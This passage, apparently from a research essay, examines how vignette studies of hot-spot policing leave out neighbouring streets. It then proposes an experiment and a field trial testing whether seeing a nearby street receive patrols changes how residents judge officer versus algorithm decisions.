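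Most people living on high-crime "hot-spot" streets in Phoenix, Arizona, wanted a larger police presence on their block, according to a survey cited by Uding, Kuen and Dong in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. This is consistent with the support for gunshot sensors on Chicago's South and West Sides. These findings give less reason to assume that households on Alder Street will resent the patrols there, and they help explain why households on Birch Street might.

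### The neighbour who is missing from the experiments

The Flint complaint involved a comparison with the house next door, and hardly any of these studies includes such a comparison. Hobson and colleagues came closest by telling participants that sending officers to the hot spot would leave fewer for other areas. But none of the participants lived in those other areas, and every version of the hot-spot scenario included the same trade-off, so its effect is unknown.

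The omission could distort the results. Hobson and colleagues point out that employees can often see how an employer treats their co-workers, while people who deal with the police seldom see what happens to others. They suggest this may be one reason procedure matters so much in studies of policing. People who do not know what outcomes others received may judge whether an outcome was fair by how fair the procedure was.

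Residents of neighbouring streets can see when the police patrol one street and not the next. If the suggestion is right, they will rely less on how the police made the decision and more on this visible difference in treatment. Vignettes that leave out the neighbours would then exaggerate how much a fair procedure or a human decision-maker can calm people down.

A visible difference might instead make people care more about procedure, because the difference needs justifying. Someone whose neighbour gets a new water pipe may accept it quickly on learning that the neighbour's house is 40 years older, but might be furious to learn that a council member had asked for it.

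Most of these experiments also show each participant only one version of the decision. This is good practice, since people who see both may guess what the researchers want. But neighbours see both when one household gets the patrol and the next does not, and they talk about it. A difference that hardly affects ratings when separate groups judge each version could cause arguments among residents who can compare the two.

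Hermstrüwer and Langenbach defend vignettes by citing research in which such experiments predicted real behaviour remarkably well. That research supports using vignettes as evidence about the situations they describe, but it gives less support for extending their results to a situation with an important extra element, particularly one that lasts for weeks.

No published study, including work from 2025 and 2026, seems to have directly tested how people react to learning that a similar street nearby got patrols when theirs did not. An experiment could tell some people only that their street had missed out on patrols, and tell others also that the next street, with almost the same crime record, had got them. Half of each group would read that an officer had chosen, and the other half that an algorithm had. The results would show whether knowing about the next street changes how much people mind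 an algorithm making the choice.

Such an experiment would need about 3,100 people to have a good chance of detecting whether the neighbour changes the effect of the algorithm by a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of that size between two groups takes only about 800 people. The experiment would need more because the researchers have to compare one difference with another. Hobson and colleagues' sample of 642 would be much too small, but Schiff and colleagues' would be big enough.

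A field trial would be more convincing, because residents would be reacting to real patrols. In *Assessing community consequences of implementing hot spots policing in residential areas*, Kochel and Weisburd describe a design that researchers could adapt. They randomly assigned 71 hot spots in St. Louis County, Missouri, to extra patrols, problem solving or standard policing, and surveyed a panel of residents. A new trial could also survey households one street outside each hot spot, asking what policing they had noticed there, whether they thought it was fair and why they believed it was happening.
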